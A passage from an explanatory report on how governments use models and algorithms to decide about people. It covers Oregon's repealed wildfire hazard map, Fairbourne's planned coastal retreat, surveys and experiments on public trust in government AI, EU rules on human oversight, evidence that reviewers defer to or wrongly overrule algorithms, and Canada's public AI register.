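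Willamette Week's *Lawmakers and Gov. Tina Kotek Try to Control Damage From Fire Maps* (2025) reports 644 appeals. By then Governor Tina Kotek had told the department to accept appeals, but it would not send them to hearings until the legislative session ended, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Wildfire Hazard Map Appeals Referrals*. Some owners may not have known they could appeal. A Jackson County commissioner said her county government owned 122 high-hazard lots but had received notice about only 31, according to the Rogue Valley Times' *Citizens pack the house in White City to voice concerns over wildfire*. Some of the other lots may have been outside the interface, but she said the department had blamed a lack of resources for the missing notices.

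The Senate voted unanimously for repeal in April 2025, and the House followed in June, by 50 votes to 1 according to Bend Source. Kotek signed the bill on 24 July. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 83* (2025) declared every order that had put a property in a hazard zone "null and void", so no series of hearings ever established how often the map was wrong about individual lots.

Rural critics objected that the state claimed to know each property's danger without anyone having seen the property, according to The Bulletin's *Oregon lawmakers repeal controversial wildfire hazard map*. The Oregon Senate Majority Office said in its statement on the vote, *Broad-based Collaboration Will Replace Flawed Wildfire Maps to Protect Oregon Communities* (2025), that the map did not correctly represent how conditions varied between properties. That was fair, but the legislature had itself told the modellers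 to classify individual properties and to leave out what their owners had done to protect them.

### Did insurers use the map?

Many owners feared that they would lose their insurance if their property was given a high hazard class. In 2022 the state regulator sent every relevant insurer a formal inquiry, which the law requires them to answer truthfully. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Insurance companies not using state wildfire risk map* (2022) reported that all of them denied using the map to set premiums or decide whom to cover, and that none planned to. The regulator also checked the new premium proposals that insurers must file with it, and none included the map.

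The first finding is based on the insurers' own statements, but the filings support it. Insurers also had little need for the map because they already used private models with more detail about each property. From January 2024 a new law banned them from using any state wildfire map to raise premiums or to cancel or refuse to renew a policy.

The fear had some basis, though, because insurers had been raising premiums and dropping customers in fire-prone areas. Someone who got a high-hazard letter and a cancellation in the same summer could easily link the two. Oregon's insurer of last resort had 1,360 active policies in 2021 and 2,585 in 2025, still a tiny share of the state's total of about 1.6 million policies. In March 2025 two state lawmakers asked companies to stop dropping customers based on their internal maps, as OPB's *Oregon lawmakers ask insurers to pause dropping policies based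 on internal wildfire* (2025) reported.

Repeal did not affect those internal maps. The state had published its method and data and offered a hearing, while insurers do not disclose their models. But the insurers' models can account for cleared brush and fireproofing, and since 2024 insurers have had to recognise such work when they set premiums and decide whom to cover. This was the issue that angered many owners most, and on it the insurers' models could be fairer to Gail than the state's.

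### What Oregon gave up

The legislature removed the duties before they took effect, so no house lost an existing protection, but the duties would have covered all high-hazard areas. The state now offers a model code for defensible space and a building code for fire-prone areas, but local governments may ignore both, and the building code covers only new buildings. Sellers no longer have to say whether the state has classed their land as part of the wildland-urban interface, according to *SB 83 A Staff Measure Summary* (Pischke, 2025).

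The Oregon State Fire Marshal says the state kept its grants and free home inspections, and that the inspection recommendations are advisory only. Headwaters Economics' *Tracking Western states' diverse approaches to wildfire building codes* found that by April 2026 only California and Colorado had mandatory wildfire codes in effect statewide.

Voluntary rules suit owners who object to being told how to garden, but they do less for their neighbours. Wind-blown embers are the main way wildfires spread in extreme conditions, so one badly kept property can endanger the houses around it, even if their owners look after their own land carefully.

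KERA News' *As wildfires get worse, some states are struggling to pass fire protection* (2026) describes a similar dispute in Washington state. Conservation groups objected that clearing vegetation would destroy bird habitat and remove trees that cool buildings in heat waves. A fire map could not show these harms. In 2024 the legislature dropped the vegetation requirements and ordered new maps, which officials expect to release in December 2026. In August 2026 fires around Spokane destroyed more than 800 homes and other structures. The fire service had called cleared vegetation its main protection, but the losses do not prove that the dropped rules would have saved those structures.

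### How Fairbourne got an end date

Fairbourne is a village of about 410 homes and 850 people on the coast of north-west Wales, according to GeoGarage's *Fairbourne in north Wales* (2019). It lies so low that it can flood from the sea, the Mawddach river or groundwater. As the sea rises, much of the village would be below normal high tide within about 50 years, according to MACC Hub's *Fairbourne Coastal Risk Management Learning Project*.

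In 2013 Gwynedd Council adopted a shoreline management plan, which sets out how the authorities will treat each stretch of coast. The council's *West of Wales Shoreline Management Plan Frequently Asked Questions* explains why it singled out Fairbourne. In some places, people can protect individual houses or gradually rebuild further inland, but the council thought neither was possible in Fairbourne. It expected the whole village to be lost without its defences. It also said the defences needed maintaining in the short term, and that other places would eventually face the same problem.

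The plan commits Fairbourne to "managed realignment", which means letting the shoreline move inland, but gives no fixed year, according to Cambrian News' *Will Fairbourne be returned to the sea by 2054?*. Press reports often say that the plan ends the village's defences in 2054, but that year comes from a later masterplan by several agencies, as The Citizen's *Gone in 30 years?* explains. Project slides published by APSE, an association for council services, described the masterplan as a process "to decommission the village, over a long period of time".

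A date like that depends heavily on the projected rate of sea-level rise. If a village's defences can cope until the sea is 30 centimetres higher than in 2014, they would reach their limit in 2054 at a rise of 7.5 millimetres a year, in 2074 at 5 millimetres, and in 2044 at 10 millimetres. A difference of 2.5 millimetres a year therefore moves the date by 10 or 20 years, which matters to someone deciding whether to buy a house there.

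### Why dearer homes get longer protection

Sea level alone does not decide when to stop defending a place, because engineers can usually build a bigger wall. Planners therefore also compare what a defence costs with the damage it prevents:

benefit-cost ratio = value of damage avoided ÷ cost of defence

A benefit-cost ratio below 1 means the defence costs more than it saves. Suppose two invented villages, Lowmarsh and Highsands, each have 400 homes and identical stretches of coast. In Lowmarsh a home is worth £150,000 and a year's use of it £7,500, so protecting the village for 20 years preserves 400 × £7,500 × 20, or £60 million, before discounting. In Highsands both values are three times as high, so the same protection preserves £180 million. As the sea rises, each 20 years of defence costs more than the last.

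| Period | Cost of defence | Lowmarsh ratio | Highsands ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–20 | £15 million | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Years 21–40 | £40 million | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Years 41–60 | £100 million | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Lowmarsh's defences stop being worth their cost after 40 years, so a planner who followed the ratio would set the end date then. Highsands would keep its wall for at least another 20 years, only because its homes are more expensive. The sea is just as high in both places and threatens the same number of families.

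A government could correct for this by counting households instead of property. In the last period the wall costs £250,000 per home in either village, so the government would defend both or neither. It could also give more weight to a pound lost by a poor household than to a pound lost by a rich one.

There is still a good argument for considering property values. Spending £250,000 to keep a family in a £150,000 house for 20 more years is a poor use of public money if the government could buy them an equivalent house on higher ground. For the whole of Lowmarsh, new homes would cost £60 million and the wall £100 million. But the argument works only if the families get the new homes, because otherwise the government saves £100 million while the residents lose £60 million.

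### What the plan meant for residents

Most people in Fairbourne first heard about the plan from a BBC Wales investigative programme in 2014, the year after the council adopted it. Residents have said since then that house prices fell and that buyers struggled to get mortgages. Owners could lose money in this way decades before they lost any land, partly because a 30-year mortgage taken out in 2025 would run past 2054, and few lenders want a loan to last longer than the house.

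The project set up to prepare Fairbourne ran a counselling scheme and a "Tea & Cake Club". Its staff argued that rising seas, rain and waves would affect the village regardless of the plan. The case for an early warning rests on that argument. With 40 years' notice, residents can decide whether to repair, sell or stay, and a council can help people move gradually instead of finding shelter for 850 of them after a flood. Withholding the warning would have protected house prices for a while, but the next buyers would have borne the loss.

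But early warning requires someone to tell residents before they hear the news on television, and to be able to say where they will go. In 2014 the council was not ready to do either. Residents also asked why the authorities had named Fairbourne when nearby stretches of coast faced the same sea. One told Cambrian News that the council had "picked on us".

They did find experts to support them. Graham Hall, a former Aberystwyth University geologist, wrote an alternative plan that two outside academics endorsed. Cambrian News' *Authorities dismiss alternative plan for Fairbourne endorsed by leading scientists* reported that the council and Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator, reviewed his work and rejected it. The two bodies may have been right on the science, but neither was an independent judge, because Natural Resources Wales had compiled the original plan and the council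 had adopted it.

The authorities' language has softened. *Hope lives on for village at risk from rising tides* (Hughes, 2025) described 2054 as a "potential tipping point" in September 2025. Natural Resources Wales has reshaped the shingle ridge that shelters Fairbourne and called maintaining the defences a priority, according to Cambrian News' *Fairbourne beach to be reprofiled to protect village from the waves*. The council had always said it would maintain the defences in the short term, so this is not a reversal. The Independent reported that the regulator has promised to defend Fairbourne until 2054 only as long as funding lasts.

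### Who pays when the model is wrong

Property owners in Oregon had much better formal rights than residents of Fairbourne. On the day the state published the revised map, it sent certified letters to owners who faced duties, and each could appeal the class assigned to an individual lot. Fairbourne's residents had no individual ruling to appeal because the plan covered the whole village. They could lobby the council or commission their own scientific research.

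Formal rights do not explain the outcomes, because Oregon's appeals had barely begun when politicians stepped in. The scale of the impact is a more likely explanation. Oregon legislators had a reason to act because about 106,000 lots were affected, many of them concentrated in a few rural counties, whereas Fairbourne has 850 people.

Neither government offered to compensate owners if their homes lost value. Oregon expected owners to pay for most of the work, with grants for some, and British law gives people no general right to compensation when they lose their homes to the sea. Owners therefore bore much of the harm from any error. If Oregon's modellers overestimated the danger on a lot, the owner would have cut back trees or bought more expensive materials unnecessarily, though the work might still have been useful in a fire. If they underestimated it, the owner would have had no duty to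 prepare and perhaps no warning.

The stakes are higher in Fairbourne, where an error in either direction hurts the residents. If the sea rises more slowly than projected, some of them will have sold their homes cheaply or put off repairs needlessly. If it rises faster, they will have to leave sooner, with less time to save for another home.

Planners could reduce one of these harms by tying the end of maintenance to a measured sea level instead of a year, so that a slower rise would automatically give the village more time. Lenders would still be wary because they would not know which year to plan for. To reassure them, a government would have to promise to buy the homes at a stated price, and so take on the risk that its projections were wrong.

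## Surveys and experiments on trust and human review

Homeowners in Oregon and residents of Fairbourne judged official models after learning what those models meant for their own homes. Most people who answer surveys about government AI have had no such experience, so their answers show what the public expects before anything goes wrong. Experiments can also test how people react to a decision they dislike. Many laws rely on officials who check a machine's output to catch its mistakes, and separate research tests whether they do.

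### Six expectations of government AI

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people in its member states how government agencies might use AI in future. Respondents rated their confidence in six outcomes from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or more counted as confident, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as not confident. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives these averages:

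| Expected outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People had more faith in AI to make government cheaper and more convenient (output legitimacy) than to make it fair or open (throughput legitimacy). The pattern held across age groups, education levels and most countries.

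On human oversight, 36 per cent of people were not confident, and almost the same share were confident. Across the six questions, up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they did not know, so a low share of confident answers does not mean that everyone else expects the opposite outcome.

In the survey, 35 per cent of people were confident of none of the six outcomes, 25 per cent of one or two, 19 per cent of three or four, and 22 per cent of five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", but it includes people who answered "don't know" for all six outcomes. The OECD's grouping also puts someone who gives every outcome a 5 among the very sceptical and someone who gives every outcome a 6 among the very positive, although their answers differ by only one point on an 11-point scale.

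People who trust their national government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries where trust is high are not reliably more hopeful. Norway and Estonia were among the countries where more than 40 per cent of people had low confidence. The share of people who were confident of nothing also rose with age, from 24 per cent of those under 30 to 41 per cent of those aged 50 and over, and was higher among people with less education.

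Confidence was much higher among people familiar with AI. About three in ten people who said they could explain AI to someone else were confident of five or six outcomes, compared with one in ten of those who did not know the term. People who already like the technology are also more likely to read about it, so government efforts to teach people about AI might not raise confidence.

The OECD warns that many respondents may have used "AI" as shorthand and based their answers partly on media stories and their general view of government. Its own chapter similarly simplifies the Dutch benefits scandal by attributing false fraud accusations against 26,000 families to an AI system.

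The best predictor of confidence in government AI was the belief that government would regulate new technologies appropriately. The OECD sees the potential for a virtuous cycle in which better governance raises trust. That may be right, but the same people answered both questions on the same day, and someone who expects governments to do things well will tend to answer both favorably. Only a survey that followed the same people before and after a change in the rules could separate the two explanations.

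### British doubts and a global poll

British opinion looks less favourable when a poll forces people to choose. *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, from the British research foundation Nesta, reports a survey of 2,050 UK adults from November 2025. Forty-one per cent leaned towards the view that AI is "dangerous and/or unproven" and should stay out of the public sector, while 29 per cent wanted agencies to adopt it widely. The first option combined two opinions, since a person can think AI unproven without thinking it dangerous.

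The most common worry about introducing AI was that staff would rely on it too much and lose judgement and skill, which 45 per cent of people named. More people favoured than opposed AI in health care (38 to 31 per cent) and transport, but more opposed than favoured it in policing, defence and social care.

In one poll, a minority of Britons trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, but the exact share is unclear. The article gives 23 per cent, while Nesta gave 40 per cent in its press release about the poll and did not explain the difference.

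People were much more positive after learning about one particular tool. Nesta ran 18 workshops of about three and a half hours each, in which 137 people examined Magic Notes, software that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Afterwards, 74 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, though only 29 per cent in the general poll supported AI in social care. The comparison makes the workshops look a little more effective than they were, because Magic Notes leaves the decision about care to the social worker and so avoids most of what people fear. Nesta also has an interest in showing that its own consultation method works. Still, the gap suggests that a general question about "AI in social care" is a poor guide to how people will judge a specific use.

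Some evidence seems to point the other way. The Collective Intelligence Project, which polls people around the world about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and found that 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Its earlier publication, *How the World Lives with AI*, reported that 58 per cent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The group's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent as the share who thought AI could make better decisions, probably because someone confused the two questions.

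Respondents were comparing AI with politicians, and many of them have a low opinion of politicians. Nearly half said they stayed out of community decisions partly because their view would change nothing. People may also think a machine could decide better without wanting it to. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked how people would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 per cent chose to decide for themselves with an AI that explained the issues. Few wanted to hand the decision to anyone else, whether an AI (3.7 per cent) or another human (8.4 per cent).

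Even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 per cent of respondents said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never make the rules everyone lives under. A government would not persuade these people to accept such decisions by citing a low error rate.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes survey rounds of about 1,000 people each between March and August 2025. Agreement that AI could decide better rose slightly with each round. Participants also trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them. The sample came from an online recruitment service, and two-thirds of it was under 35, so the results are weak evidence about the older people who depend most on health and care services. The organisers say the sample does not represent any country's population.

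### Teachers or prisoners first

Survey questions about AI are abstract, but in spring 2021, while Germany was still rationing Covid vaccines, Lünich and Kieslich gave 1,602 Germans a specific decision to judge. They first asked how people would feel if various groups got the vaccine early. On a scale from 1 to 5, priority for teachers averaged 4.31 and for prisoners 2.09.

Each person then read one of four randomly assigned versions of a vaccination plan. Either Germany's standing vaccination commission or a computer system had drawn up the plan, and it put either teachers or prisoners first. A well-designed formula could have put either group first, because both faced a high risk of infection. Respondents rated how far they accepted the decision, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it. The researchers combined the four ratings into a measure of legitimacy.

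A plan that put teachers first scored 3.34 out of 5, and one that put prisoners first scored 2.68. The 0.66-point drop is clear but smaller than one might expect, given that people liked priority for prisoners more than two points less than priority for teachers. Many were evidently willing to tolerate a choice they would not have made.

Lünich and Kieslich expected people who trusted the decision-maker to accept an unwelcome plan more readily. Trust made no measurable difference, whether the decision-maker was the commission or the computer. They concluded that in this situation it does not matter who decides.

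The study found no sign that people marked a plan down because a computer had made it. The starting levels of legitimacy were almost identical, at 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the computer. But the study did not directly test whether people blame a machine more than a human for the same unpopular choice. The researchers tested whether trust worked differently for the commission and the computer, but their model appears to assume that the penalty for choosing prisoners was the same for both.

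The result fits several of the disputes in this report. Pupils in England objected to having their grades lowered, and residents at Stanford objected to missing out on vaccine doses. Both groups would probably still have objected if a committee had made the same decisions by hand.

### When a machine replaces politicians

An experiment on the European Union's budget had a different result. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, which Lünich co-wrote, compared three ways of dividing the money between policy areas: EU politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, and politicians choosing among options suggested by an AI system. The 572 respondents tended to see decisions by the AI system alone as illegitimate.

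Respondents minded AI advice much less. They rated the mixed arrangement as highly as the existing one for the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, and lower only on whether citizens have a say.

The two experiments may have had different results because the machine replaced different kinds of decision-makers. The German vaccination commission consists of unelected experts, so giving its task to a computer takes no power from voters, whereas an AI system that sets the EU budget takes over a job that voters gave to politicians. The order of vaccination can also look like a technical matter once a country has agreed to protect those at highest risk, while a budget has no agreed goal to optimise. Neither study tested this explanation, and the designs differed in other ways. For example, the German researchers deliberately included an outcome that people disliked, which makes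 it harder to notice who decided.

Earlier laboratory results are just as mixed. Lünich and Kieslich describe experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed a human. Logg and colleagues found that ordinary people followed an algorithm's advice more closely than advice from other non-experts, but this preference disappeared when the human adviser was an expert. That last finding is probably the most relevant to public services, where the alternative to a formula is usually a doctor, a teacher or a trained assessor. In the experiment on vaccine lotteries, people much preferred a committee of doctors to chance, which also suggests that they are inclined to favour expert judgement.

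### Helping the losers to accept a decision

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a result as fair when they did not get their way. Every method of rationing depends on it. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested one way to strengthen it.

Researchers built a voice-based AI interviewer that talked to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. Software then estimated how far each person would support a given proposal and placed everyone on a chart. Users could click on a figure to read that person's story and hear parts of the interview. The software showed users three people with contrasting views before they could move on to the decision.

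The experiment had 181 participants, and all faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate than those who had not, and thought the people who disagreed with them were more rational and more worthy of respect. However, chart users did not consistently become more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them, and some felt a stronger sense of division.

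Nobody in the experiment lost a hospital bed or a university place, so the effect might vanish when the stakes are real. Hearing other people's stories might also make a bad decision feel legitimate. An 80-year-old in Bavaria who had listened to a nurse describe her ward might have accepted her place in the queue more calmly, even though the scoring rule that put her there was wrong.

Lost trust also has practical consequences, because people can refuse what a government offers. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulated an aid organisation that used machine learning to distribute equipment such as solar panels in a community. Simulated residents lost trust when they or their neighbours fared badly, and then began refusing help. Software that had to estimate residents' trust distributed the equipment more fairly than software that knew their trust levels or ignored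 them, but it met fewer of the organisation's goals. The residents behaved as programmed, so the simulation shows what would follow if people reacted this way but is not evidence that they do.

### A gap in the research on climate

Comparable experiments on climate decisions seem to be rare. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025. They counted 29 on security, 26 on health care, 21 on public administration and 17 on education, but they had no category for climate or the environment. Only about one study in eight used a survey experiment.

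The search may have missed some relevant work because it looked for studies that mention AI, and an experiment on flood maps or drought insurance might never use the term. Still, the gap in research on climate policy makes it risky to apply findings about vaccines to fire maps or coastal defences. A vaccine queue lasts a few months and everyone eventually reaches the front, whereas a hazard classification can apply to a house for decades and affect its sale price. People also can't check a forecast for 2054 against what happens in time to contest it. Researchers could adapt the German design fairly easily by telling participants that either an engineer or a model had chosen which of two villages would lose its sea wall, and varying which village it was.

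### What European law requires

The surveys suggest that people want a human to keep the final say. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has offered a similar protection since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies to any automated system, including a simple points table.

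There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still state their case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could ask a clerk to press a button after each result and say that a human had decided. European data protection authorities have tried to close it by advising that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

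The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the designer's side. Under Article 14, companies must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

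Organisations that use such a system must assign the task to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and health services, grading students and triaging emergency patients. A ban on overrides like the one in Australian aged care would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

They do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

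The Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Stanford's vaccine formula and Bavaria's random ages would probably fall outside it, even though anyone harmed by them had as much reason to want a human check. Article 22 might have helped in Bavaria, but only if delaying a vaccination by a few weeks counted as a significant effect.

### Reviewers who agree too easily

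*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that officials keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. He thought the promise of a human check made the problem worse by making it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for everyone involved to avoid blame.

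*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly a machine's answer can sway even specialists. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The least experienced readers were correct about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

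Danger does not necessarily make people more careful. Lünich and Kieslich cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people followed a robot's directions in a simulated emergency even after seeing it make mistakes.

Reviewers also miss discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is a serious problem for any law that relies on reviewers to protect minorities. A single biased recommendation usually looks reasonable, and a person reviewing one file cannot see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of cases.

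The British worry about lost skill also has some support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics adopted it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, competent reviewers may lose some of their skill within a few months of a system's introduction.

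### Reviewers who disagree too often

A reviewer who often overrules an algorithm does not necessarily improve its decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they used information the algorithm lacked.

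An invented benefits office shows why overrides can so easily backfire. Its software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An official named Petra reviews them all. She is good at spotting mistakes and corrects 40 per cent of them, but she also wrongly changes 10 per cent of the correct decisions. If e is the share of decisions the software gets wrong, f the share of those that the reviewer fixes and w the share of correct decisions she spoils, the error rate after review is:

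e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × w

This comes to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15 per cent. Petra has raised the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 150, because the software made nine correct decisions for each mistake. She would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if the share of mistakes she fixed were more than nine times the share of correct decisions she spoiled.

Now suppose she reviews a case only if the person appeals. Of 120 people who do, 60 have received a wrong decision.

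| Arrangement | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A colleague who approves nearly everything | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Petra reviews all 1,000 cases | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Petra reviews 120 appeals | 24 | 6 | 82 |

Petra is equally skilled in the last two rows, but she does better in the last one because the people who appealed had already picked out the doubtful cases and could tell her what the software did not know. This is a good reason to fund appeals before routine sign-off. But 40 people with wrong decisions never appealed, and in real life such people may be too ill or too poorly informed to do so. An agency would have to look for them itself, for example by thoroughly checking a random sample of cases.

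Reviewers do better when they have their own source of information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. They could read the allegations and look up the family's history. Australian assessors can also gather their own information, because they visit the older person at home. The clinicians who review refusals for Medicare see only the file that the software has already assessed.

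Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the case and approve or reject it. An agency could run a simple trial by planting known mistakes in reviewers' files, then counting how many they catch and how often they change correct decisions.

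His proposal would cause delay. Greece had a few weeks to set up border testing in 2020, and a full public review might have continued past the tourist season. Holding a new system to a standard that the old one never met would also be unfair. An algorithm with a weak reviewer may still make fewer mistakes than overworked staff without an algorithm, so a trial should measure both.

### Canada's public register

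People cannot appeal against a system they do not know about, so several governments have begun to publish lists of the AI they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so, and in November 2025 Canada published a register for its federal government. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 of its entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*.

An entry in the register gives the system's name, purpose, developer, main users and stage of development, and usually lists the data it uses. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, and many of these search, translate or summarise documents. A little over a fifth of all the systems use personal information. A journalist or member of parliament can now see, for example, that the border agency's SSAName3 tool flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data.

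A traveller flagged by SSAName3 would learn much less from its entry. Das and colleagues found almost nothing there about how officers review the flags, and the entry gives no indication of whether officers treat a flag as a hint or as an order to search. Most entries also lack an explanation of how staff learn to use a system or recognise its failures. Many describe tasks in which mistakes are inevitable, such as classifying documents, with no mention of possible mistakes.

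An "internal" tool can still affect the public. One system picks out the "essential details" in employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and an official then decides. If the software leaves out a detail that would have helped the applicant, the official may never look for it and may sign a refusal without having seen it.

Some systems are missing from the register. The immigration department's Chinook, which helps staff process visa, study permit and work permit applications, is not listed under that name, although lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. The register covers only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations, though some of the rest may have no AI to report. Canada also requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems, but Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 government tools, of which only 4 per cent had a published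 assessment.

The researchers describe the result as "visibility without contestability". The criticism is fair as a reading of the register's text, but they did not study what happens in the offices that use the software. The quality of an agency's entry may not reflect how careful its reviewers are, or whether it has any. Classifying the entries also required judgement, and the researchers did not calculate how consistently different readers would have done it.

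Even a register with little detail tells the public more than many Australian agencies do. Each entry would be more useful to someone with a grievance if it stated what the system can decide about a person, who can change the result and how to ask them. Agencies could also report each year how many of the system's outputs their staff changed and how many appeals succeeded. If staff changed none of 50,000 outputs, the system might be excellent, but an auditor would have reason to check whether anyone was reading them.
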